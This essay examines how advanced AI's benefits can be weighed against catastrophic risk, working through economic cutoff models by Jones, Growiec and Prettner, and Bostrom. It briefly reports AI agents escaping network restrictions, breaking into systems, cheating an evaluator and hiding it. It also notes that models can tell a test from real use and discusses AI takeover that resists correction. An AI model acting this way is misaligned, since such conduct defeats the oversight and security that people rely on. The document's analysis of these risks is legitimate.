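# Weighing the benefits of advanced AI against its catastrophic risks, and the comparison with other dangerous but valued activities

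## What is being weighed, and what weighing requires

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to speed up medicine and science and make the world much richer. Many people at those companies also think it could kill a large part of humanity, or everyone. Economists, philosophers and the companies' own leaders disagree about whether these two prospects can be weighed against each other, and people on all sides compare AI with older activities that are dangerous but valued, such as surgery, flying and nuclear power. In October 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*.

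According to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening* (2026), Altman would turn down a guarantee against major hacks, scams and misuse if it meant giving up AI's benefits, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm with AI. But he says the world should not accept "the really catastrophic risks", including "a serious loss of control to AI".

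Altman, then, is weighing when he discusses hacks and scams. He compares benefits and risks in a common unit, so that enough of one can make up for the other. He stops weighing when he turns to loss of control. He may mean that no benefit could ever make up for a catastrophe of that size, or that a benefit could, but only if the chance of the catastrophe were tiny. The difference matters because, although everybody refuses the catastrophe itself, a company building advanced AI has to decide whether to accept some chance of it, and nobody yet knows how to bring that chance to zero.

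### Hopes and fears

Supporters' hopes usually start with medicine. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that AI could contribute to enormous advances in biology, neuroscience, economic development and world peace. Even *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which is mostly about dangers, says AI could bring longer healthy lives and unprecedented prosperity. Some supporters also see AI as protection against other dangers. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes to five speakers the argument that humanity already faces nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, and that advanced AI could deal with threats that humans cannot. Most of these benefits are still forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than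 100 experts, notes that people already use AI to good effect in healthcare, research and education, though far more in some countries than in others.

Critics most fear that people will lose control of AI systems, or that someone will use one to kill large numbers of people. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, while others find such outcomes implausible. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. It is uncertain how much the models would help, since a novice would still need equipment, regulated materials and the skill to carry out difficult procedures.

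A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm to a large part of humanity, up to and including extinction. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. The catastrophe probability, which people in the field often call "p(doom)", is the chance that a given course of AI development ends in an existential catastrophe.

Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. Later events make that judgment less reassuring. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, describes incidents at OpenAI between May and July 2026. During cybersecurity training and tests, AI agents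 (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. People did stop the agents, so the episode falls well short of what critics fear most, but the panel cautions that this does not prove people could stop more capable ones.

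### A case where weighing is easy

The usual tool for weighing is expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. With outcomes numbered 1 to n, probabilities p and values v, the formula is

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Take a treatment that cures 90 patients in 100, leaves 9 as they were and kills 1. Suppose that each patient has 20 years left to live, and that the illness makes each year worth half a healthy one. An untreated patient then has the equivalent of 10 healthy years ahead. A cure raises this to 20, a gain of 10. Death lowers it to zero, a loss of 10. Compared with doing nothing, the expected value of the treatment is

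0.90 × 10 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × (−10) = 8.9 healthy years per patient

Most patients would take the treatment, but whether it is worth taking depends on how bad the illness is, as well as on the 90 percent chance of a cure and the 1 percent chance of death. Suppose the illness is a mild rash, and a year with it is worth 0.99 of a healthy year. Over 20 years, the untreated patient has the equivalent of 19.8 healthy years to lose and only 0.2 to gain. The expected change from treatment is 0.90 × 0.2 − 0.01 × 19.8 = −0.018 healthy years, so the same treatment with the same odds is now worse than no treatment.

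Five features of the medical case make this sum easy to do and easy to trust.

One requirement is a common unit. The treatment's benefits and harms are both measured in healthy years, so nobody has to decide how much money makes up for a death. The benefits people expect from AI include wealth, knowledge and, on Altman's list, "people having the agency". Someone has to choose an exchange rate before any of these can be weighed against lives.

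Doctors also know the probabilities, because they have counted outcomes in earlier patients, but nobody has such a count for AI catastrophes. Many of the possible harms from the most advanced systems have never happened, and nobody can list them all, as *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave no estimate of the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. The figures that circulate, including some from the companies' own staff, are personal judgements. Even a much narrower quantity, how much AI helps a would-be weapon maker, is hard to measure. Treaties and national security laws obstruct direct tests, so researchers often give people harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear whether evaluations in this area overstate or understate the danger.

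The loss from the treatment is also bounded, because when it goes wrong one patient dies and the other 99 are no worse off. A second drug could have the same average results, including one death per 100 patients, but kill no one in 99 batches out of 100 and all hundred patients who take the remaining batch. The two drugs would have the same expected value, but many people would hesitate over the second and not the first. An existential catastrophe is like the bad batch, but with everyone alive taking it.

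Consent is also simple here, because the same patient bears the risk of dying and might get well, and has agreed to the treatment knowing the odds.

Doctors can also learn from failures. If the treatment kills five of the first hundred patients instead of one, they lower the dose or stop. People can learn in a similar way from smaller AI failures, as in the inquiry into the OpenAI incident, but not from extinction. Short of extinction, governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed.

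### Whose lives go into the sum

The hundred patients in the medical example already exist, so the example leaves out the choice that has the largest effect on calculations about extinction, which is whether to count people whose existence depends on what we do. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, count. Extinction is then terrible because it kills some eight billion people and deprives them of the rest of their lives, but the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss, since nobody exists to miss out. On the impersonal view, the good lives of people who might come to exist also count, so the loss includes all of those lives too.

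Made-up numbers can illustrate the gap between the two views. If the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss on the person-affecting view is 8 million lives. If humanity, should it survive, would go on to have a hundred times as many people as are alive today, the expected loss on the impersonal view is 800 million lives higher at the same probability.

How much the benefits count also depends on the view taken. If AI brings a cure for cancer ten years sooner, it saves people now alive who would otherwise have died before the cure arrived. On the person-affecting view, this benefit counts in full and is weighed mainly against the danger AI poses to those same people. On the impersonal view, a ten-year delay looks small compared with a future that may last many thousands of years.

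Both the person-affecting view and the impersonal view have problems. Any large policy changes who meets whom, and so which children are born, which means that few of the people alive in 2150 would have existed under a different policy. A strict person-affecting view therefore gives almost no reason to object to a choice that leaves the people of 2150 badly off, as long as their lives are still worth living. On the impersonal view, possible people are so numerous that their interests can outweigh those of everyone now living, who might have to give up a great deal for a very small reduction in the probability of catastrophe. There is also the question of whose lives count. *Why They Disagree* records four speakers who argue that AI could carry Earth-origin life and the human legacy beyond Earth. Anyone who gives such successors' lives the same weight as human lives would consider human extinction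 a smaller loss.

### Three questions that people run together

Disputes about AI's benefits and risks tend to mix up three questions:

1. Do the benefits and the risks share a scale?
2. If they do, what does the scale say?
3. Who may act on the result?

Judging that a benefit outweighs a risk doesn't settle who may take the risk. A doctor may be certain that healthy years capture everything at stake, and that a treatment would add 8.9 of them, and still have no right to give it to a patient who refuses. Someone can believe that a cure for cancer could in principle outweigh a small probability of catastrophe, and even that it does, while denying that a few companies may run that risk on everyone's behalf. Conversely, people who think benefits and risks can't be compared on a common scale still have to decide somehow, and might leave the matter to a vote.

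Part of the dispute over Altman's remark is about who may act. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, took Altman to be telling the public to "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful", as TechSpot reported. Marcus is objecting that the person weighing the benefits against the risks also stands to profit, and that objection would hold even if Altman had weighed them correctly. Altman, for his part, rejects the view that AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should keep it and share out the gains. He called that arrangement "a completely unacceptable trade-off", according to Stanciuc.

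### When a comparison carries over

Altman has long set AI beside other dangers. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2023 he argued that the benefits outweigh the costs, and remarked: "We work with dangerous technology that could be used in dangerous ways very frequently", according to The Star's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is 'most important step yet'* (2023). The remark is true, and it works as a compressed argument from analogy. Written out in full, such an argument has four steps:

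- A familiar activity is acceptable.
- Certain features make it acceptable.
- The new activity has those features as well.
- So the new activity is acceptable.

The short version of the argument skips the two middle steps, which are the difficult ones. AI and surgery are both dangerous and useful, but that isn't enough to make AI acceptable. Danger is not why people accept surgery, and usefulness alone would justify too much, including forced experiments on prisoners if they were useful.

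One way to find the features that justify the verdict is to remove them one at a time and see whether it still holds. If the patients had refused the treatment, a doctor who gave it to them would be committing assault, even though the expected value would still be 8.9 healthy years. If the odds were a guess, no responsible hospital would offer the treatment as routine, and it would belong in a trial that began with a few volunteers. A critic who wants to reject the comparison with AI therefore has to point to a difference like consent or known odds, because any two activities also differ in thousands of ways that are as irrelevant as the colour of the hospital.

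Showing that an analogy fails does not show that AI is unjustified. If AI lacks a feature that justifies surgery, the comparison with surgery doesn't support AI, but AI may have a justification of its own. A comparison can also be a source of useful methods, even if it doesn't show that AI is justified. Qinghua Lu, an expert in AI engineering, uses comparisons this way in the press release of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). People in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reports, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. Lu thinks AI developers should adapt those practices, but adds that they may not be enough as agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

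A drug trial is informative because the drug acts the same way in the trial as it will in later patients. But Bengio and colleagues found that AI models have become better at telling a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than a good trial result. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI leaves open whether today's safeguards will still work once agents can understand and plan around them.

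## Putting growth, longer lives and extinction in one equation

Economists use the choices people make about small dangers to estimate the monetary value of preventing a death. Some have used this value to ask how high a probability of catastrophe would be worth accepting for the growth and longer lives that AI might bring.

### Turning a risk of death into money

Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their chance of death, or must be paid to accept a small increase, scaled up to one death. It is not the price of any particular person's life, and hardly anyone would accept certain death for $10 million.

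In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe two main ways to find the figure. Researchers can ask people what they would pay for a little more safety, or they can look at what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on wages and European agencies on surveys. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used a figure of $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

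*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) applies this unit to AI. Jones, an economist at Stanford University, values the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at $10 million, or $250,000 per year of life. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six years of consumption, a ratio Jones calls v. Growth also adds to consumption, so he can put growth and the danger of extinction in one equation.

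### When to switch the AI off

Imagine a society that can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use makes consumption grow at the rate g, and each year also carries a chance δ that the AI kills everyone. After T years, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics short, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount every year for ever. If u(c) is the utility (roughly, the wellbeing) that a person gets from consuming c, and death counts as zero, society should choose the T that makes this product largest:

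e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives δu(c) = g·u′(c)·c, where u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. Dividing both sides by δ·u′(c)·c gives the stopping rule:

v(c*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c)

Another year of AI brings extra consumption of g and carries a chance δ of losing something worth v. Society should continue with AI while δ × v is smaller than g. Population size doesn't affect this condition, because everyone shares both the growth and the risk.

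Jones takes g = 10%, about five times the growth rate of the US economy over the past 150 years, and δ = 1%, a value he describes as "completely made up". At the start, the risk from a year of AI is equivalent to losing 0.01 × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption, while growth adds 10%, so AI is worth using. It stays worthwhile until v rises from 6 to g/δ = 10. How long that takes depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

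With γ = 1, called log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If today's consumption is 1, then v = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when consumption is e⁴, or about 55 times today's. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. Under log utility, that risk is acceptable in exchange for making people 55 times richer if humanity survives.

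With γ = 2, utility is ū − 1/c, where ū is a constant, and each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. The slope u′(c) is 1/c², so v = (ū − 1/c) / (1/c) = ūc − 1. Because v is 6 when c is 1, ū must be 7, and

v = 7c − 1

This reaches 10 when c = 11/7, or 1.57. Society runs the AI for only 4.5 years, becomes 57% richer and accepts a 4% chance of extinction.

If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, below today's v of 6, and society never switches the AI on for any γ of 1 or more. Cutting growth to 5% while leaving δ at 1% has the same effect. Under log utility, the answer therefore falls from 40 years to none as δ rises from 1% to 2%, a range that Jones says our uncertainty surely covers. At a δ of 1.5%, the formula gives just under seven years and a risk of about 10%.

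Jones also points out that v rises with wealth when γ is 1 or more, so rich people should be warier of the gamble than poor people. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average has a v of 2.5 and would switch the AI on even at δ = 2%, while someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would refuse even at 1%.

### Why infinite wealth is worth so little risk

When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and cannot rise above 7, so even infinite wealth would increase it by only a sixth. Someone choosing between keeping today's standard of living permanently and a gamble on infinite wealth or death would accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of death, about 14%.

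Jones's fuller model brings this down further. Adopting AI now carries a single, immediate catastrophe probability, and if humanity survives, the future plays out year by year. Without AI, consumption still grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which amounts to a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date and discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births. For γ = 2, with m for mortality and g for growth, total welfare comes to

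W = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

The first term is the welfare people would have with unlimited consumption, and the second is the welfare they lose because their consumption is limited. Without AI, W is 350 − 25 = 325. With AI and 10% growth, it is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. Society should go ahead with AI if (1 − p) × 341.7 is more than 325, where p is the probability of catastrophe. The cutoff probability, above which society should not go ahead, is 4.9%.

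If AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, W would be 350 and the cutoff 7.1%. That is half of the 1 in 7 above, because ordinary growth would have delivered half of the discounted gain anyway. Jones's cutoffs for different levels of risk aversion are:

| Risk aversion γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
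| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers values above 1.

### Why longer lives change the answer

The table's largest jumps within a row come from lower mortality, at least when γ is 2 or 3. Suppose AI also halves the death rate to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, W becomes 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or 458, and the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29%.

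The ceiling on utility limits the value of extra consumption but not of extra years of life, which Jones describes as "in the same units" as existential risk. People already face a baseline risk of death from disease and old age, so a technology that lowers this risk can make up for some of the danger it creates. The effect doesn't depend on halving mortality, which is a bold assumption. In the same formula, cutting the death rate by only a tenth, to 0.9%, gives a cutoff of 9.7%, twice what growth alone would justify.

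In Jones's model, people who care more about the distant future accept less risk, as long as AI brings only wealth. When he lowers the discount rate, after accounting for births, from 1% to −0.45%, the cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. The cutoff approaches zero as the weight on the future grows, because an endless future is at stake and wealth can improve it only slightly.

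With halved mortality, the same change instead raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. Deaths enter the formula the same way as discounting. At the lower discount rate, the first term of W is 7/0.0055 without AI and 7/0.0005 with it, so cutting mortality by half a percentage point makes the future eleven times as valuable.

Much of that factor of eleven comes from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster for ever, and his sum counts all the additional people, as the impersonal view requires. He gives another example to show that the result does not depend on endless population growth. If the same number of people are born each year and each of them lives twice as long, total welfare doubles, and someone who gives every generation equal weight would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. That is still a large risk, though well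 below 91%. Both calculations also assume that a society that turns AI down keeps its present mortality for ever, which few people would predict.

No discount rate is neutral. Economists often use 3 to 5% a year. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, shows that if lives are discounted at 5%, one person alive today counts for more than eight billion people 500 years from now.

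### Which results survive other assumptions

Two of Jones's findings hold for any reasonable numbers, provided that utility has a ceiling. The first is that when γ is above 1, no growth rate, however high, can raise the cutoff past 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v), the value given by a simple choice between today's standard of living and infinite wealth. With γ = 2, this limit is 14% if a year of life is worth six years of consumption, and 25% if it is worth three. The second is that longer lives raise the cutoff by a lot. The 40 years, the 55-fold gain and the 33% risk, by contrast, depend on a δ that Jones invented and a growth rate that he chose to favor the case for AI. Forecasts of growth differ widely. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) contrasts models of explosive growth with a 2025 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects much more modest gains in the near term and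 warns that saving costs is not the same as making people better off.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions this ceiling in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, using evidence on how much more people pay for safety as they get richer. When income rises by 1%, the value of a statistical life rises by about 0.5 to 1%. Combined with a v of 6, this implies a γ between 0.3 and 0.8, well below the 2 that Jones favours, and utility then has no ceiling. With γ = 0.8, g = 10% and δ = 1%, society in Jones's simple model would keep the AI running for ever, even as the chance of survival shrinks towards zero, because the utility of those who survive grows faster than the chance of survival falls.

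Some readers will take that as a reason to distrust low values of γ, and others to distrust the model. The evidence can't settle which is right, because it comes from people whose incomes differ by modest amounts and who face small chances of death. Applying it to a 55-fold rise in income and the death of everyone requires a large extrapolation. Much of macroeconomics assumes a γ above 1, as does Jones, but nobody has observed the ceiling on utility that produces his cautious results.

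Lashkari also asks what happens if people don't trust any single probability. One response is to assume the worst value in the plausible range. Someone who decides this way and thinks δ lies between 1 and 2% would never switch on Jones's AI if γ is 1 or more.

### A planner who refuses almost any risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious conclusion than Jones. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their view, the economy would grow explosively only if such an AI also took over the important decisions, because slow human decision-makers would otherwise limit growth. Takeover can lead to extinction if the AI has the wrong goals from the start, or if it begins with good goals but later goes wrong and resists correction.

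An imagined planner who wants what is best for people compares this gamble with a future of ordinary growth at 1.75% a year. In the main case, γ is 2, the discount rate is 3% and AI raises growth to 30%. The planner goes ahead only if the probability of immediate extinction is below about 1 in 87,000, which Growiec and Prettner round to 1 in 100,000. Under log utility, with all else equal, the cutoff is 45%.

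Jones's cutoffs also fall when γ goes from 1 to 2, but only to a few percent, while Growiec and Prettner's fall to a thousandth of one percent. The gap comes from a difference in the value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of what a person needs to survive, and set utility to zero at that level. With γ = 2, utility is then 1 − 1/c, and a year of life is worth c − 1 years of consumption. Their formulas and cutoffs imply a starting c of about 47,000, so a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, against 6 in Jones's model. Even in a rich country, the average person does not consume 47,000 times what it takes to stay alive. With a starting value of 7, which gives Jones's figure of 6, the same formulas put the cutoff at about 8%. Under log utility, their original starting value makes a year of life worth only about 11 years of consumption, which is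 why their log results look much like his.

They extend Jones's analysis to dangers that arrive late. In one scenario, AI makes humanity rich and then certainly destroys it at a known date. In the main case, their planner accepts this only if that date is at least 379 years away. With the starting value of 7, about 85 years would be enough. In another scenario, the chance of extinction keeps rising as the economy grows. Their numerical search found no acceptable rate of increase, and they report that the planner would never build such an AI. That conclusion is too strong, because a slow enough increase would leave the planner almost as well off as with perfectly safe AI, which the planner prefers to no AI.

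So the planner's near-total refusal follows more from the assumed value of life than from the economics of AI. Their model also leaves out longer lives, the benefit that changed Jones's cutoffs most. They acknowledge that the gamble would be more attractive if AI protected people from other dangers, but add that AI could equally make those dangers worse.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

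A society that expects AI to arrive regardless of what it decides can still spend money on making AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a benchmark. The disease threatened to kill about 0.3% of people, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back on economic activity to avoid it. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least that large. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 the US economy produces per person each year.

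How much society should spend depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With γ = 2 and no weight on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If society also counts a future population as large as today's, optimal spending rises to 29.5% of GDP a year.

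Nobody knows these inputs, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount of safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of all runs, but zero in a third of all runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, lowering the assumed risk from 1% to 0.1% is enough to make the best amount zero. Spending at least 1% of GDP is therefore a good bet on Jones's assumptions, but that conclusion depends on a guess about how well safety spending works.

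The parallel with Covid-19 has weaknesses. Jones himself says that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4% of GDP was the ideal amount. Lashkari objects that Covid deaths were plain to see and the costs of fighting the disease were well defined, whereas the benefits of investing in AI safety are less clear. He also suggests a comparison with climate change, on which the US spends roughly 0.6 to 1.2% of GDP.

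Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that taking extinction seriously may make people less willing to pay for prevention. Selfish people discount the future because they may not live to see it, and it makes no difference to them whether they die alone or with everyone else. People who care about their descendants partly discount their own deaths less, because their children will live on, but extinction would kill their descendants too. A higher risk of extinction therefore makes everyone more impatient, and the benefits of prevention come later. In Jones's model, however, doubling the risk raises the best level of spending on prevention from 15.8 to 23.2% of GDP. The two results are compatible if we separate risk that spending can remove from risk that it can't. More removable risk makes prevention more valuable, while more unavoidable risk makes it less valuable because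 the future it protects is less likely to happen.

Shulman and Thornley argue for using cost-benefit analysis on such risks. A government that acted fully on the impersonal view, they argue, would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its present citizens, who would vote it out. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what citizens would pay for safety, governments already use it, and it supports far more prevention than the US now funds. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and suppose that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. Even at $7 million a life, and after discounting at 7% a year for ten years, those lives are worth $646 billion. The weak point is the 0.1 percentage point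 reduction, which they defend as a modest assumption but cannot measure. Their argument also covers only spending to reduce a danger, and doesn't show that the same method can justify letting a company create one.

### Models from 2026

More recent models drop some of Jones's simplifications. Jones treats the danger as fixed, though he notes that delaying AI until safety work has reduced the danger might be best. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) includes that possibility. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable, and safety research, which lowers the danger of every later system. Developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety research before developing the AI, the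 chance can fall to 8%. Customers then lose 13% of the value of five years of services, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

The delay sacrifices so little because computing power keeps growing. In Gan's scenario it quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can use much of the rest for safety. The model doesn't establish how productive safety research is, and the 8% figure assumes the lowest productivity at which Gan's delayed plan still meets its guarantees on danger and delay. Gan also declines to convert services and risk into one unit. By Jones's cutoffs for γ = 2 and 10% growth, an 8% risk would be too high if AI brought only growth, but acceptable if it also halved mortality. A 75% risk would be too high in either case.

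Jones's equation also assumes a single typical person who receives the average gain. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) separates ordinary households from the owners of AI companies, and lets the households veto AI at some cost to themselves. If they are risk-averse enough, they use the veto even when the total gains are large enough for the owners to compensate them in full. They do so because they fear futures in which humanity survives but AI takes over their work and its owners keep the proceeds, not because of the risk of extinction. If they can insure themselves against that outcome by buying shares in the AI companies, they no longer block AI that would bring a net gain, as long as a veto would cost them something.

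Using a cutoff probability also assumes that someone can apply it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the single decision-maker with companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In its model, once the market is large enough, the companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

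## Surgery or Russian roulette

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes the race between AI companies as a game of Russian roulette in which the gun points at everyone. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said governments are guilty of "a total dereliction of duty" for allowing it (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). Russell thinks that the head of every leading AI company would like to stop, but that investors would remove anyone who stopped alone. He had used the same image in 2024 at an event of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, where he added that the companies were playing "for private gain".

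Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, think the odds are much worse than one in six, comparing them to a revolver with "a live round in almost every chamber". They argue that controlling a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would require people to explain its choices, predict them, and check both the explanations and the predictions, and that this is impossible even in principle. They want a pause and see no hurry to develop superintelligence.

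The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make human extinction an academic subject, thinks there is a reason to hurry. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book against superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without bypass surgery, the patient may live for several more months while the risk of a fatal heart attack slowly grows. The surgery could kill the patient, but if it works, it brings many more years in better health.

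### The argument in five steps

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows:

1. Without superintelligence, everyone now alive will die, after about 40 more years on average.
2. If superintelligence goes well, medicine will reverse ageing and people can expect to live about 1,400 more years.
3. If it goes badly, it kills everyone at once. The probability of this is x.
4. The better choice is the one that gives people now alive more expected years of life, adjusted for how good those years are.
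5. So launching superintelligence now is better than never launching it, as long as x is below about 97%.

The 40 years are roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the world's median age (a little over 30). The 1,400 years come from the annual death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07%. At a constant annual death rate, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate, and 1/0.0007 is about 1,400.

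The general rule follows in two lines. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Never launching gives each person q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years. Launching gives q₁/m₁, but only with probability 1 − x. Launching is therefore better if (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is larger than q₀/m₀, which means

x < 1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀)

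With 40 and 1,400 years and no change in quality, the right-hand side is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. Bostrom also works out the cutoff probability for a much smaller gain of 20 years:

| Years left after success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

A revolver with five of its six chambers loaded has an 83% chance of killing. By this rule, someone with 40 years left should pull the trigger if surviving meant 1,400 years of life. Jones's cutoffs also rose sharply when AI lengthened lives, but he only halved the death rate, whereas Bostrom divides it by 35.

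### When to operate

People could also launch later, once safety research has made the system less dangerous. A heart patient can likewise wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first. In Bostrom's model, the catastrophe probability starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction g every year, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt), with r = −ln(1 − g). Meanwhile people keep dying at the rate m₀. Someone who launches after t years can expect this many years of life:

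E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term covers life before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to launch:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If t* is negative, the best time to launch is now. Otherwise, it is as soon as the catastrophe probability has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this threshold is a 19% chance of killing everyone. People should wait eight months to launch if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%.

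Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. Suppose the risk is 50% and research removes only 1% of it a year. Waiting another year then lowers the risk by half a percentage point, but 2.5% of people die in that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting isn't worth it. If research removes 90% a year, the risk falls from 50% to about 1% in 1.7 years, and little risk is left to remove. Long waits make sense at rates in between, where each year of research removes enough risk to justify the delay, but removing most of it takes years.

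Bostrom then adds three complications, one after another. The table gives his best waiting times for a starting risk of 50%.

| Risk removed per year | Basic model | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good | And risk aversion | Risk at launch in the last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | launch now | never | launch now | launch now | 50% |
| 0.1% | launch now | 142 years | launch now | 1.9 years | 49.9% |
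| 1% | launch now | 29 years | launch now | 4.4 years | 47.9% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 4.2% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.3% |

Discounting makes the biggest difference. People who care 3% less about each successive year value 1,400 expected years as much as 33 undiscounted ones, and 40 expected years as much as 18. The reward shrinks from 35 times what they already have to less than twice. In the simple choice between now and never, the cutoff falls from 97% to 44%. It is 61% with a discount rate of 1.5% and 32% with a rate of 5%.

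If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the 44% goes back up to 72% and the waits get shorter. This effect has a limit, because a better life after launch also makes it more important to survive the launch. When research removes 10% of the risk each year and the discount rate is 3%, even an infinitely good life doesn't justify an immediate launch if the risk is above 34%.

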